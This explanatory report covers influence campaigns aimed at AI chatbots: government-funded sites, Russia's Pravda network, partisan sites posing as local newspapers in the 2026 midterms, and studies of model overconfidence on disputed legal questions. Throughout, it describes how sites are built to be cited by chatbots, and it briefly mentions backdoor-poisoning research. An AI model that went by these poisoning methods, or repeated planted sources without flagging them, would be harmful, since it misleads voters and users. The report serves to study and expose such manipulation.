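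Perplexity's spokesperson, Beejoli Shah, replied that the product provides citations and links so that people can read the original text and reach their own conclusions. The reply appears in Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of the Drop Site article. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude relies on other companies' tools to search the web, so its results can vary, and that it regularly reviews cases where users see low-quality sources. Google declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond.

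Parscale says he hid nothing, because his public filings disclose the websites. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Washington Examiner. He denied running a foreign influence campaign and said his team was correcting false claims by Iran. The newspaper agreed that he and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents. Craig Holman of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, objected that he had never known a lobbyist to manipulate search results.

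Parscale is right about the filings, and anyone who scrolls to the bottom of a page can see who paid for it. But most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, according to Drop Site News. If people mainly encounter the material through chatbots, most of them will see the disclosure only when the chatbot includes it.

### The Hanover Institute

A second Israeli project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, looked even more like scholarship. It uploaded 124 "research papers" between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026). The papers ran to more than 560,000 words in total, and none named a researcher. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes them as AI-written. Most headlines were questions a user might ask a chatbot, such as whether Israel is committing genocide in Gaza.

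A New York media company called Piro ran the site, working through Havas for the Israeli government's advertising agency, though the site at first claimed to have no outside funding. Much of the reporting on both projects comes from outlets that are strongly critical of Israel's government, including Porath's +972 Magazine. But The Jerusalem Post independently examined Piro's filings and confirmed the link to the agency.

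Hanover's funding page now names Piro, Havas and the advertising agency. It says the institute stopped calling itself "independent", "nonpartisan" and "neutral" once the funding relationship was on record, though Hanover still calls itself an "Institute". The page also maintains that the funder does not choose topics or approve findings.

Politico, which broke the story, found that ChatGPT and Perplexity repeatedly cited Hanover in answers to neutral questions about Gaza, the Israeli army, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. This is stronger evidence of reach than the Clock Tower tests, though Politico did not report how often the chatbots cited it.

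One Hanover paper is about whether Israel is deliberately starving Gaza. It summarises the findings of Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the Israeli group B'Tselem, then moves to the legal standard for intent and presents the Israeli authorities' figures on aid. Intent is a real legal issue, and a model that checked the references would find that the organisations exist. A reader could object to the order, emphasis or choice of figures without finding any false sentences.

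### The Pravda network and gaps in coverage

Russia's Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites distinct from the old Soviet newspaper, takes a cruder approach. It has published millions of pieces of propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, the company behind the browser shields in the Aslett study, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. NewsGuard also raised the possibility of "LLM grooming", in which a campaign plants falsehoods online so that chatbots will pick them up through training data or search tools.

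Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, found much less. They put 13 prompts based on Kremlin claims to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, running each prompt in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the site to support the false claim.

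They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, some of which were obscure and designed to get past safety filters, and for not separating answers that repeated a claim from those that flagged it as disinformation.

Their own explanation is the data void, a topic on which there is little reliable coverage, so that a search returns whatever exists. The citations fit this pattern:

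- *Widely debunked claims.* Three prompts produced 96 answers, none of which cited Pravda.
- *NewsGuard's prompts.* Five prompts produced 160 answers, of which 14 cited Pravda.
- *Details found only in Pravda stories.* Five prompts produced 160 answers, of which 20 cited Pravda.

The weakest step in Alyukov and colleagues' argument is their claim that successful grooming would have led to Pravda citations across all three groups. A campaign that deliberately covered subjects nobody else did would produce the same pattern they found, and they acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose. The prompts in the last group also closely matched the wording of Pravda's stories, so relevance could explain those citations just as well as scarcity. Their results are still evidence against the idea that the network had broadly changed what chatbots assert.

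They add that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence to justify their budgets. Parscale's team has a similar incentive. It told Axios that popular AI systems were incorporating information from its sites, but declined to release any data.

There is a great deal of reliable writing about Israel, so the Clock Tower sites don't fill a data void in the usual sense. But few neutral pages are devoted to a question as narrow as whether the US benefits from more military cooperation with Israel. A site can fill that gap by matching the question, even when the facts are widely available elsewhere.

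### Copies in a web archive

Drop Site News also found 912 Common Crawl captures of the network's pages from between January and June 2026. Paxpoint had the most, with 220, followed by Allyvia with 158. A capture makes a page available for training, but developers filter the archive heavily, and there is far more state media text already in training data.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, shows that archiving and training are only loosely connected. DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of archived articles to see whether it would complete them. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before the Clock Tower sites and most Pravda articles existed.

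| Material | In Common Crawl | Llama 3.1 405B's completion |
|---|---|---|
| An article on Ukrainian "biolabs" from RT, a Russian state broadcaster | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | Not reproduced |
| Articles on Glassbridge, a group of pro-China sites | Pages without their text | Not reproduced |
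| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in November 2024, about 40,000 a year later | Too recent to test |
| Clock Tower X network | 912 captures | Too recent to test |

The Glassbridge articles were missing because those sites load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run. One RT article left a clearer trace than thousands of Doppelgänger pages, possibly because the crawler had archived it so often.

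DFRLab and Drop Site News both cite an experiment by Anthropic and others in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to create a "backdoor" in a model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, which is very different from a general change of view about Israel. A closer comparison is the work by Slocum and colleagues on implanting facts in models. Implanting a belief usually took thousands of documents about one claim, whereas the 912 captures cover many subjects and may include the same page several times.

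Drop Site News also asked questions that did not seem to require a web search. It reported signs of the network's material in answers from Gemini and Copilot, and to some extent Perplexity, but not in those from ChatGPT or Claude. These tests can't establish that the models themselves had changed, because a chatbot may search without showing it and the same arguments appear in many other places. The article's headline describes the campaign as "working", which is true only in the sense that some chatbots have cited the sites.

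### Rejecting a falsehood and flagging one-sided advocacy

Citation counts can make state influence look larger than it is. In October and November 2025, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish foreign policy views, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and the dispute over Taiwan. Its *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that "state-aligned propaganda" appeared in 57% of the responses.

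Every prompt ended with "Cite your sources", which probably increased the number of citations. The category is also broad, since its most common sources included both Pravda and Al Jazeera, a large news organisation funded by Qatar. An answer counts towards the 57% even if it cites a state outlet only to report what that state claims.

ISD, which studies disinformation, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. Questions slanted in Russia's favour drew more of these citations, so a user's wording can also affect which sources appear.

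Tests of specific falsehoods are more reassuring. In August 2026, NPR found that chatbots mostly rejected false claims from foreign campaigns, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A good result for a company's chatbot therefore may not apply to search summaries.

Chatbots that are good at rejecting falsehoods may not handle advocacy as well. A claim about secret biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine is either true or false, and chatbots can retrieve published rebuttals from fact-checkers. A fact-check can't settle whether military cooperation with Israel is beneficial, because that depends on what counts as a benefit, who receives it and what the drawbacks are. Allyvia could describe the benefits accurately and leave out every drawback.

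A chatbot can warn a user about such a page only if it detects that the page argues for one side, finds out who paid for it, treats the payment as relevant to the question and mentions it in the answer. It can fail at any of these steps. The footer might not be in the excerpt, or the model might read it and give it no weight. Similarly, the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment could recognise certain statistics as impossible but gave that no weight. The chatbot also can't include a warning if its answer is only one word.

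Researchers would face a similar difficulty in scoring answers about the alliance with Israel, because they would first have to agree on what a fair answer is. By contrast, Alyukov and colleagues could mark an answer as supporting disinformation because they started with claims known to be false.

Flagging every interested source is not a good solution either, because most pages on a contested question come from someone with a stake in it, and a warning on all of them would tell users very little. Foreign agents' pages are easier to flag, because the law requires a label and all the Clock Tower sites use nearly the same sentence for it. A search tool could look for that sentence in the full page and pass it to the model along with the excerpt. This would catch Allyvia but miss the Tillbrook Institute, whose funders are American.

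## Partisan sites that look like local newspapers in the 2026 US midterms

American political groups don't have to label their websites the way foreign agents do, and some of them publish sites that look like local newspapers. Before the November 2026 midterms, NewsGuard tested seven chatbots and found that almost half of their answers cited such sites. Only one of the 168 answers called a cited site partisan. The public broadcaster NPR tested a different set of sites, which ChatGPT cited in about half of its answers and Gemini in none. Neither organisation tested whether looking like a newspaper helped the sites get cited. Chatbots also often cited an obscure election guide that didn't look like one.

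### One publication on each side in Alaska

A newspaper lookalike is a website that a political group funds and presents as a local newspaper, with a suitable name, a news layout and labels such as "independent news". Journalists call these sites "pink slime", after a cheap beef filler. In Alaska's Senate race between the Republican senator Dan Sullivan and the Democrat Mary Peltola, each side had such a site.

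The Alaska Navigator supported Sullivan. It belongs to One Nation, a group that works with Senate Republicans' main campaign fund and doesn't have to name its donors. Popular Information's *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites* describes an unsigned Navigator article from June 2026 that credits Sullivan with leading efforts against fentanyl trafficking. The article's only evidence is his vote for a 2025 bill that 83 other senators voted for. Sullivan didn't sponsor the bill and became a co-sponsor only about a week before it passed the Senate. The word "leading" exaggerates his role, but the vote is real, so a chatbot that checked it would find nothing false.

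One Nation registered the Navigator's web address in March 2026, but the site has an article dated January. According to Popular Information, the source code shows that someone added this article with FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. The site's ownership is stated only in small, faint type at the bottom. One Nation runs at least five similar sites in other states. One of them, the Peach State Post, reprinted a story from the Atlanta news site 11Alive in full and presented it as its own.

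The Alaska Independent, on the other side, belongs to American Independent Media and registered its web address on 30 May. Its name is easy to confuse with that of the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local news outlet that reported on both partisan sites in August. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Democrat Mary Peltola wins US Senate race in Alaska* (2026) reports the result but does not indicate whether either site affected it.

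Partisan sites that look like local newspapers existed before chatbots. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR, 2024) associates them mainly with conservative groups such as Metric Media but notes that they have spread across the political spectrum. Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) counted at least 51 on the Democratic side, including the Mile High Sentinel. Candidates then cited these sites in their advertisements, so their attacks seemed to come from the press. The operators of a site that CJR investigated had also sought news organisations' exemption from campaign finance rules.

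The newspaper look therefore had other uses before anyone designed it for language models. One Nation still pays to reach human readers, spending between $198,900 and $274,640 on Facebook and Instagram ads for its six sites. When a chatbot cites a site like these, the site gets readers without paying for ads.

### NewsGuard's audit

NewsGuard's analysts published their audit in Politico on 25 September 2026. They gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning lookalikes. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site. The percentages for the individual chatbots correspond to these counts, assuming that each gave 24 answers:

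| Chatbot | Answers citing a lookalike (of 24) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

The difference between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the five chatbots that scored between them are too close to rank. Claude, for example, was only one answer behind Copilot and Perplexity.

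Of the 81 answers that cited a lookalike, 80 didn't mention that it was partisan. In 13 of the 168 answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text, although other links sometimes appeared afterwards. Readers learn much less from "according to The Alaska Independent" than from "according to a site that a political group runs", so naming the source helps them judge the claim less than it usually would. The name may even make the claim more convincing.

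Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. These figures add up to the overall 48.2%, so no answer cited sites from both sides.

NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks published much more often during the period it examined, which is a plausible explanation for the gap. If citations rise in proportion to the number of articles, the left-leaning sites would have needed to publish about three times as much to explain the whole gap. The percentages alone can't show that chatbots prefer left-leaning sites, because that would require comparing sites that published similar amounts on similar races.

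NewsGuard sells ratings of news sources, so it benefits when people worry about unreliable ones. Politico published the audit but did not repeat it. NPR's investigation provides some independent support, since its reporters tested a different set of sites a month later and also found that ChatGPT cited them about half the time.

### The Kalamazoo Beacon

NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon says it covers Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but all 16 stories it had published were about McCann, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), a summary of NPR's 30 October investigation.

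ChatGPT may have described its search results accurately. A site devoted to McCann gives a lot of detail about his plans and none about anyone else's. If the search found nothing comparable from his opponents, his plan would look the most detailed whether or not it was. Judging by what is "published" also credits a candidate for the amount of text available about him, which anyone with a language model can increase.

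Anyone who browsed the Beacon's site would soon notice that every story was about the same person. A chatbot that retrieves a single article has much less evidence of the slant, because the article may look like ordinary coverage of a candidate. To detect it, the search tool would have to examine the whole site or look up its history.

The Beacon is one of ten supposed local news sites that each promote one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belong to a group of 37 sites identified by VisionHeight, a digital security firm. The group mostly promotes Democrats, and most of its sites are openly partisan. All 37 date from 15 September, and all but one were registered within eight minutes of each other. VisionHeight suspects that the operator used AI to write some of the articles, because the sites published them in large batches.

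NPR couldn't find out who runs the network. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, one of the candidates the network promoted. McCann did not respond. A chatbot therefore couldn't have named the Beacon's owner, but it could have said the owner was unknown.

The sites also had several features intended for machines:

- *News labels.* The Beacon's source code marks its stories as "news articles". Like the "ScholarlyArticle" label on the Tillbrook page, this is the publisher's own claim.
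- *Crawler permissions.* The sites explicitly allow a long list of AI companies' crawlers to copy their pages.
- *Questions and answers.* Many articles use a question-and-answer format, which can closely match what a voter types into a chatbot.
- *llms.txt files.* Each site has a plain-text list of its articles under this name. Most websites don't, according to Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington.

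Only the news label is a credibility marker. The other features make pages easier to find, read or match to a question. NPR's test can't show which features, if any, ChatGPT's search tool used. In the research described earlier, pages with schema.org labels received no more citations than other pages on the same website. This gives some reason to doubt that the news label had much effect.

### ChatGPT and Google

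NPR asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search 37 questions on 22 and 23 October. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers. Seventeen of these cited one of the sites posing as local news, and the other two cited the network's state-level sites. The problem may be worse in smaller races. ChatGPT cited the Wolverine State Report, another of the network's sites, every time it was asked about five Michigan city council candidates the site had covered.

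The reporters at first asked each question only once, and a chatbot can give a different answer the next time. After hearing from OpenAI, they repeated one query five times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers still described McCann's plan as the most detailed.

Gemini cited none of the sites, though it declined to answer seven times. The sites were also missing from the first page of Google's search results and from AI Overview, the summary above them. But Gemini cited lookalikes in 10 of 24 answers in NewsGuard's audit, so these results don't necessarily mean that Google's models are better at recognising fake newspapers.

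Google's treatment of this network is a more likely explanation. In early October, VisionHeight found at least one of the sites on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia, a well-known election reference site. A Google spokesperson told NPR that the company had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action", and that its AI features rely on its search ranking systems. If Google acted before NPR's test, Gemini may never have received the pages. A search company can remove a site for breaking its spam rules without a model judging whether the site is a real newspaper.

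OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources "so people can explore and make their own judgements". Links let people check a source, but this works poorly when the source hides who runs it. The Beacon's site, for example, had no identifiable owner.

### Whether the newspaper look mattered

The two investigations show that chatbots can cite lookalikes without warning readers. They don't show how often this happens to ordinary voters, because NewsGuard wrote prompts involving the sites it was studying and NPR asked about races and candidates that the network covered. The proportion of election questions that resemble NewsGuard's prompts is unknown. If it were one in fifty, and no other questions led to lookalikes, the rate for all election questions would be just under 1%, rather than 48%.

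It is also unclear what ChatGPT could have cited instead. Few reporters closely cover any one House district, and even fewer cover city council candidates, so there may have been a data void, as with some of the Pravda network's stories. In that case, the Beacon would have had an advantage even if it had looked like a campaign leaflet.

The network allows a rough comparison because each of the ten House candidates also had an opinion site, which published articles urging people to vote for them. Every answer that cited the network cited a supposed local newspaper or a state-level site, so none relied on an opinion site alone. This fits the idea that looking like a newspaper helps a site get cited, and so does the preference for newspapers over individuals in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. But the sites also differed in content. An article explaining McCann's position on affordability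 answers a question about affordability better than an appeal to vote for him does, and Wan and colleagues found that relevance strongly affected which page a model followed.

The Ballot Brief is evidence that chatbots will cite a site that doesn't look like a newspaper. It is an election reference site that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited it in 22% of answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026), a blog post about the Post's investigation, uses the site as an example of reference pages designed for chatbots rather than people.

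Claude at first used established nonprofit voter guides, but in the Post's second round of tests it frequently linked to the Ballot Brief, so results from one date may not hold for long. The Ballot Brief's rates also can't be compared directly with the lookalikes' because the questions were different. And a reference guide looks neutral in its own way, so the Ballot Brief's success doesn't show that presentation is irrelevant.

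To test the effect of credibility markers directly, researchers could publish the same article about McCann on two new sites, one with a newspaper's name and news labels and the other clearly marked as a campaign page. They would ask language models the same questions many times with only one site available at a time, then compare the citations and claims in the answers. They would need to use an invented candidate or wait until after an election to avoid influencing voters.

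None of the tests measured what voters believed. In February 2026, 13% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they used chatbots to get news, but that figure doesn't measure how many asked about a race with a lookalike site, read the answer and changed their minds. An answer that puts McCann first might influence an undecided voter or reach someone who had already decided to vote for him.

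The investigations also can't establish that chatbots are worse than search engines in general. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a separate investigation with NewsGuard, AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. ChatGPT did much worse than Google search on the Beacon's network, but at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page before that comparison.

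### Reliability labels beside an answer

NewsGuard's remedy is a browser extension that costs $4.95 a month. Since May 2026, the extension has shown subscribers the company's ratings of news sources inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested didn't include these ratings.

These labels would help most when outlets have similar names. Someone who saw the Juneau Independent and The Alaska Independent in the same answer would have little reason to suspect that only one of them belonged to a political network. A label beside each link could show which one did, so the reader wouldn't have to open either site or search for its owner.

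But a label beside a link doesn't change the answer. If ChatGPT puts McCann first because it found 16 articles about him, he will still be first when a warning appears next to the Beacon's name. Even a careful reader couldn't tell from the label alone which parts of the answer depended on the Beacon, or how the answer would have differed with a more balanced set of sources.

Someone also has to rate a site before its rating can be displayed. The Beacon was just over five weeks old when NPR ran its test, and an operator can register dozens of sites in minutes. Unrated sites may benefit if readers assume that no warning means approval. A label for new sites could reduce this problem by stating that a site is only a few weeks old and that its owner is unknown, without judging its articles.

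A site can also be reliable without being independent. It can report a candidate's votes accurately and still exist to get that candidate elected. Readers would learn more about the Navigator's purpose from a line such as "Published by One Nation, a Republican-aligned group" than from a score. The line would also be less open to dispute, because the publisher is on record, while a score depends on how the rating company weighs different faults.

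The extension's shields had no average effect on beliefs or news diets in Aslett and colleagues' field test, so there is little reason to expect large effects on readers. People who pay for the extension may already be more careful than most readers. Labels in a chatbot might work better because an answer usually cites only a few sources, so each one matters more, but this is untested.

Another option is to give the model the label before it writes the answer. The model could then look for other sources, attribute the claim to a partisan publisher or decline to rank the candidates. The experiments with track records and impossible statistics suggest that a model may recognise the warning and still rely on the source. It would be simpler for the chatbot's software to insert the publisher's name and political affiliation wherever the answer cites the site.

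Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, places more of the responsibility on the publishers. She told NPR that campaigns can reasonably adapt their messages for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive. In her view, the ethical course would be to disclose the funding or at least the links between the sites. A search tool would be more likely to pass on that disclosure if it were in the first sentence of each article rather than in the footer.

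## Whether models state disputed legal and policy claims as settled

A chatbot can cite a campaign's website without presenting the campaign's claim as settled, so researchers have to compare how certain the answer is with how certain it should be. Studies of legal questions suggest that language models often give firm or uniform answers where judges and other people disagree. None of these studies varied credibility markers, so they can't show whether a badge or an institute's name makes the answers more certain.

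### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. A model that answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets nine right is well calibrated on those questions. If it gets only six right, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. To calculate expected calibration error for a whole test, researchers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

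The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for forecasts stated as probabilities, penalises each answer separately:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a claim, and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A probability of 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false. If the model assigns 90% to ten claims and nine are true, its average score is (9 × 0.01 + 0.81) / 10 = 0.09. If only six are true, the average is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every claim.

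Models tend to be overconfident even when the answers are known. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average across a range of tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) used 300 forecasting questions, 40% of which had the answer "yes". Giving every question a probability of 40% would produce a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat that, by 5.7%, with a score of about 0.23. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning scored about 0.43.

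### One phrase and divided courts

Both measures require a correct answer to compare against, and a contested question has no agreed answer. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), Claude Haiku's calibration error on an educational marking task was 0.051 on 1,887 decisions where the human annotators were unanimous and 0.209 on 213 where they split two to one. The study counted the majority's label as correct, so some of the extra error may come from the labels. Lower confidence may be appropriate when trained annotators disagree.

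When a disputed question has no agreed answer, researchers can substitute something else for it, but every substitute has a weakness. US appeals courts, for example, have disagreed about whether a robber who holds people at gunpoint without touching them has "physically restrained" them, which can lengthen the sentence. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) discusses *United States v. Deleon*, a case in which the phrase was at issue. Suppose, for illustration, that seven appeals courts have said no and three have said yes, and that a model gives "no" a probability of 90%.

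One substitute is a later ruling by a higher court. If the Supreme Court says no, the model's Brier score on this question is 0.01, and if it says yes, the score is 0.81. But a single ruling is almost no evidence about calibration, because a well-calibrated model should be wrong on one in ten of the questions it answers with 90% confidence. A proper test would need many questions, all decided after the model's training ended so that the rulings couldn't be in its training data. The Supreme Court leaves most disputes alone, and its rulings partly make the law rather than uncover an existing answer. Rulings also can't be used to check a policy claim such as whether a $20 minimum wage eliminates 90,000 jobs, because no court will decide it.

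The spread of expert opinion is available sooner, but the share of experts who hold a view isn't the probability that the view is correct. If seven out of ten courts agree, the model's 90% looks 20 points too high compared with their 70%. However, later courts may have followed earlier ones rather than reaching independent opinions, and a large majority of experts can be wrong.

A small panel is an even weaker standard. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models marked the same answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the marking rules didn't cover a point, two examiners interpreted them one way and the third another, and both interpretations were coherent. Of the 26 models, 22 matched or came close to the majority interpretation. Anyone who chose a model for its agreement with the panel would also adopt that interpretation,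 even though only one more examiner held it than held the alternative.

Researchers can also ignore the probability and check whether the answer attributes the claim and mentions the opposing view. "Most appeals courts say no, but several say yes" would pass, and researchers wouldn't have to decide which courts are right. But a model can pass by adding "some disagree" to everything, including questions the evidence has settled. It can also pass by mentioning the opposing view in half a sentence after three paragraphs of argument against it.

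The 90% is also ambiguous. It could be the model's estimate of how the Supreme Court would rule, how a typical appeals court would rule, or which reading of the words is correct. If a state's own appeals court has ruled, the question is settled there for now, because the state's trial courts have to follow that ruling. A firm answer can therefore be right in one state and wrong in another, so a fair test has to specify the place and the date.

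### How certain models are about the law

Early research on legal errors dealt mostly with answers that anyone could check. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues, examined legal content invented by models that are now obsolete. According to *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), by Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, one problem the 2024 paper described was that models cited real cases for rulings those cases did not contain.

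Newer models can still be very confident when they are wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna 1,000 multiple-choice items about the legal points that court decisions established. When the researchers removed the correct option, the model should have declined to choose, but it picked one of the remaining options 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Ignoring answers with a stated confidence below 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but finding that threshold required questions with known answers.

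*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) measured how often chatbots reached the wrong legal conclusion while rating their confidence at nine or ten out of ten. This happened in 31.7% of cases for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2. ChatGPT's rate doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, since a model that is 93% sure should be wrong about 7% of the time. Meta AI's rate is harder to reconcile with such high confidence. The study treats these rates as a measure of risk rather than calibration.

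For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 federal appeals decisions in which one of the judges dissented. They changed the names and had a model summarise the facts and the best arguments on each side. They then asked three models which party should win, 20 times per question, using settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

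When asked the same questions repeatedly, Claude 3.5 gave contradictory answers to 10.6% of them, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. A legal expert who compared contradictory answers from the same model found no unsound analysis in them, only differences in the weight given to each argument. Someone who asked only once would have received a competent opinion for one side, with no sign that asking again might produce the opposite answer.

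Consistent answers aren't necessarily better. Claude 3.5 gave the same verdict all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time across the full set. The model was badly overconfident if its consistency reflects confidence, but the experiment can't establish that because nobody asked the model for a probability. The court's majority is also a questionable standard in a split case, and all three models are well out of date.

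In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) found even greater uniformity in GPT-5. They reused an experiment in which 61 federal judges decided whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a car accident. Nebraska law would give the injured passenger $750,000 for pain and similar harms, while Kansas law would limit her to $250,000. In some versions, the court sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the state where the accident happened. In others, it sat in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experiment's designers took that state to be the one where both people lived.

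GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. In one South Dakota version, which had a sympathetic victim and an accident in Nebraska, GPT-5 applied the Kansas limit in all 25 runs. Only about 18% of the judges who received that version applied the limit, though few judges received it.

Posner and Saran score this as perfect obedience to the law, but they doubt that the South Dakota standard has only one right answer. Judges may have used the discretion the standard gives them to avoid a limit they thought unjust. If so, GPT-5 treated a disputed question as settled. Its written opinions could still have acknowledged the opposing argument, but a count of verdicts wouldn't show that.

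"Reasonable" is an even looser standard. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 26 models and 500 people for numbers in 25 situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat for repairs. About half the people gave the reasonable number and the rest gave the ideal one. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range but varied less. Models occasionally treated a variable standard as a fixed rule, and they tended to favour governments and companies more than people did.

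Less variation doesn't by itself show excessive certainty, because asking one model 20 times is different from asking 20 people. A model that always gives a number near the middle of the human range may be answering well. The problem arises when a user takes "24 hours" as the law. Patel and colleagues required answers to be a number only, which left no room for a caveat that opinions vary.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had 40 models vote on 1,749 Supreme Court cases and found that the models clustered more tightly than the justices did. The votes don't show how confident each model was.

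### New wording, new arguments and altered texts

If a model's confidence reflects the state of the law, rephrasing a question shouldn't change the model's answer. Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 invented insurance disputes. In one, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks and the paint ruins a wall. Her policy covers water damage from an "internal source". The researchers asked 15 models about each dispute in nine ways, for example by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" or by asking whether the model agreed that the person was *not* covered.

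Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. GPT-4, the strongest model tested, accounted for five of those combinations. It was much steadier than the rest, with at least eight wordings agreeing in 68 of the 138 disputes. The overall result overstates the problem for current chatbots, because most of the models were small or had little training beyond pretraining. One wording, which asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, is confusing for people too.

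The researchers also compared the models' probabilities with the share of people, out of about 30 per dispute, who thought the loss was covered. With the best prompt wording, GPT-4's probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the human answers. In the bathtub dispute, GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought the loss was covered.

American judges have begun to consult chatbots on the ordinary meaning of legal terms, including "physically restrained". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that this practice assumes the term has one correct meaning. In a hard case there may be no such meaning, but most criticism has focused on whether a model can find it.

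Arguments matter as well as wording, and advocacy pages consist largely of arguments. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, took 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty set-ups of other and overlapping models then acted as judges, each seeing one argument per side. For any two advocates, persuadability is:

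persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won, and n is the number of cases. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. Because the advocates argued both sides at random, a judge that ignored their skill would score about zero. On average, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

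A judge should respond to good arguments, so some persuadability is desirable. In one of their smaller tests, which is more relevant to a page like Tillbrook's, each model decided a case from the facts alone and then saw a single argument for the other side, with no reply. The table shows how often this reversed the verdict and how often swapping the order of two competing arguments did. The last column shows how often each model gave its usual verdict when it saw no arguments.

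| Model | Reversed by one opposing argument | Reversed when the argument followed its own earlier verdict | Reversed by swapping the order | Usual verdict, no arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% | 11% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% | 18% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 75% | 22% | 89% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% | 24% | 88% |
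| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% | 26% | 94% |

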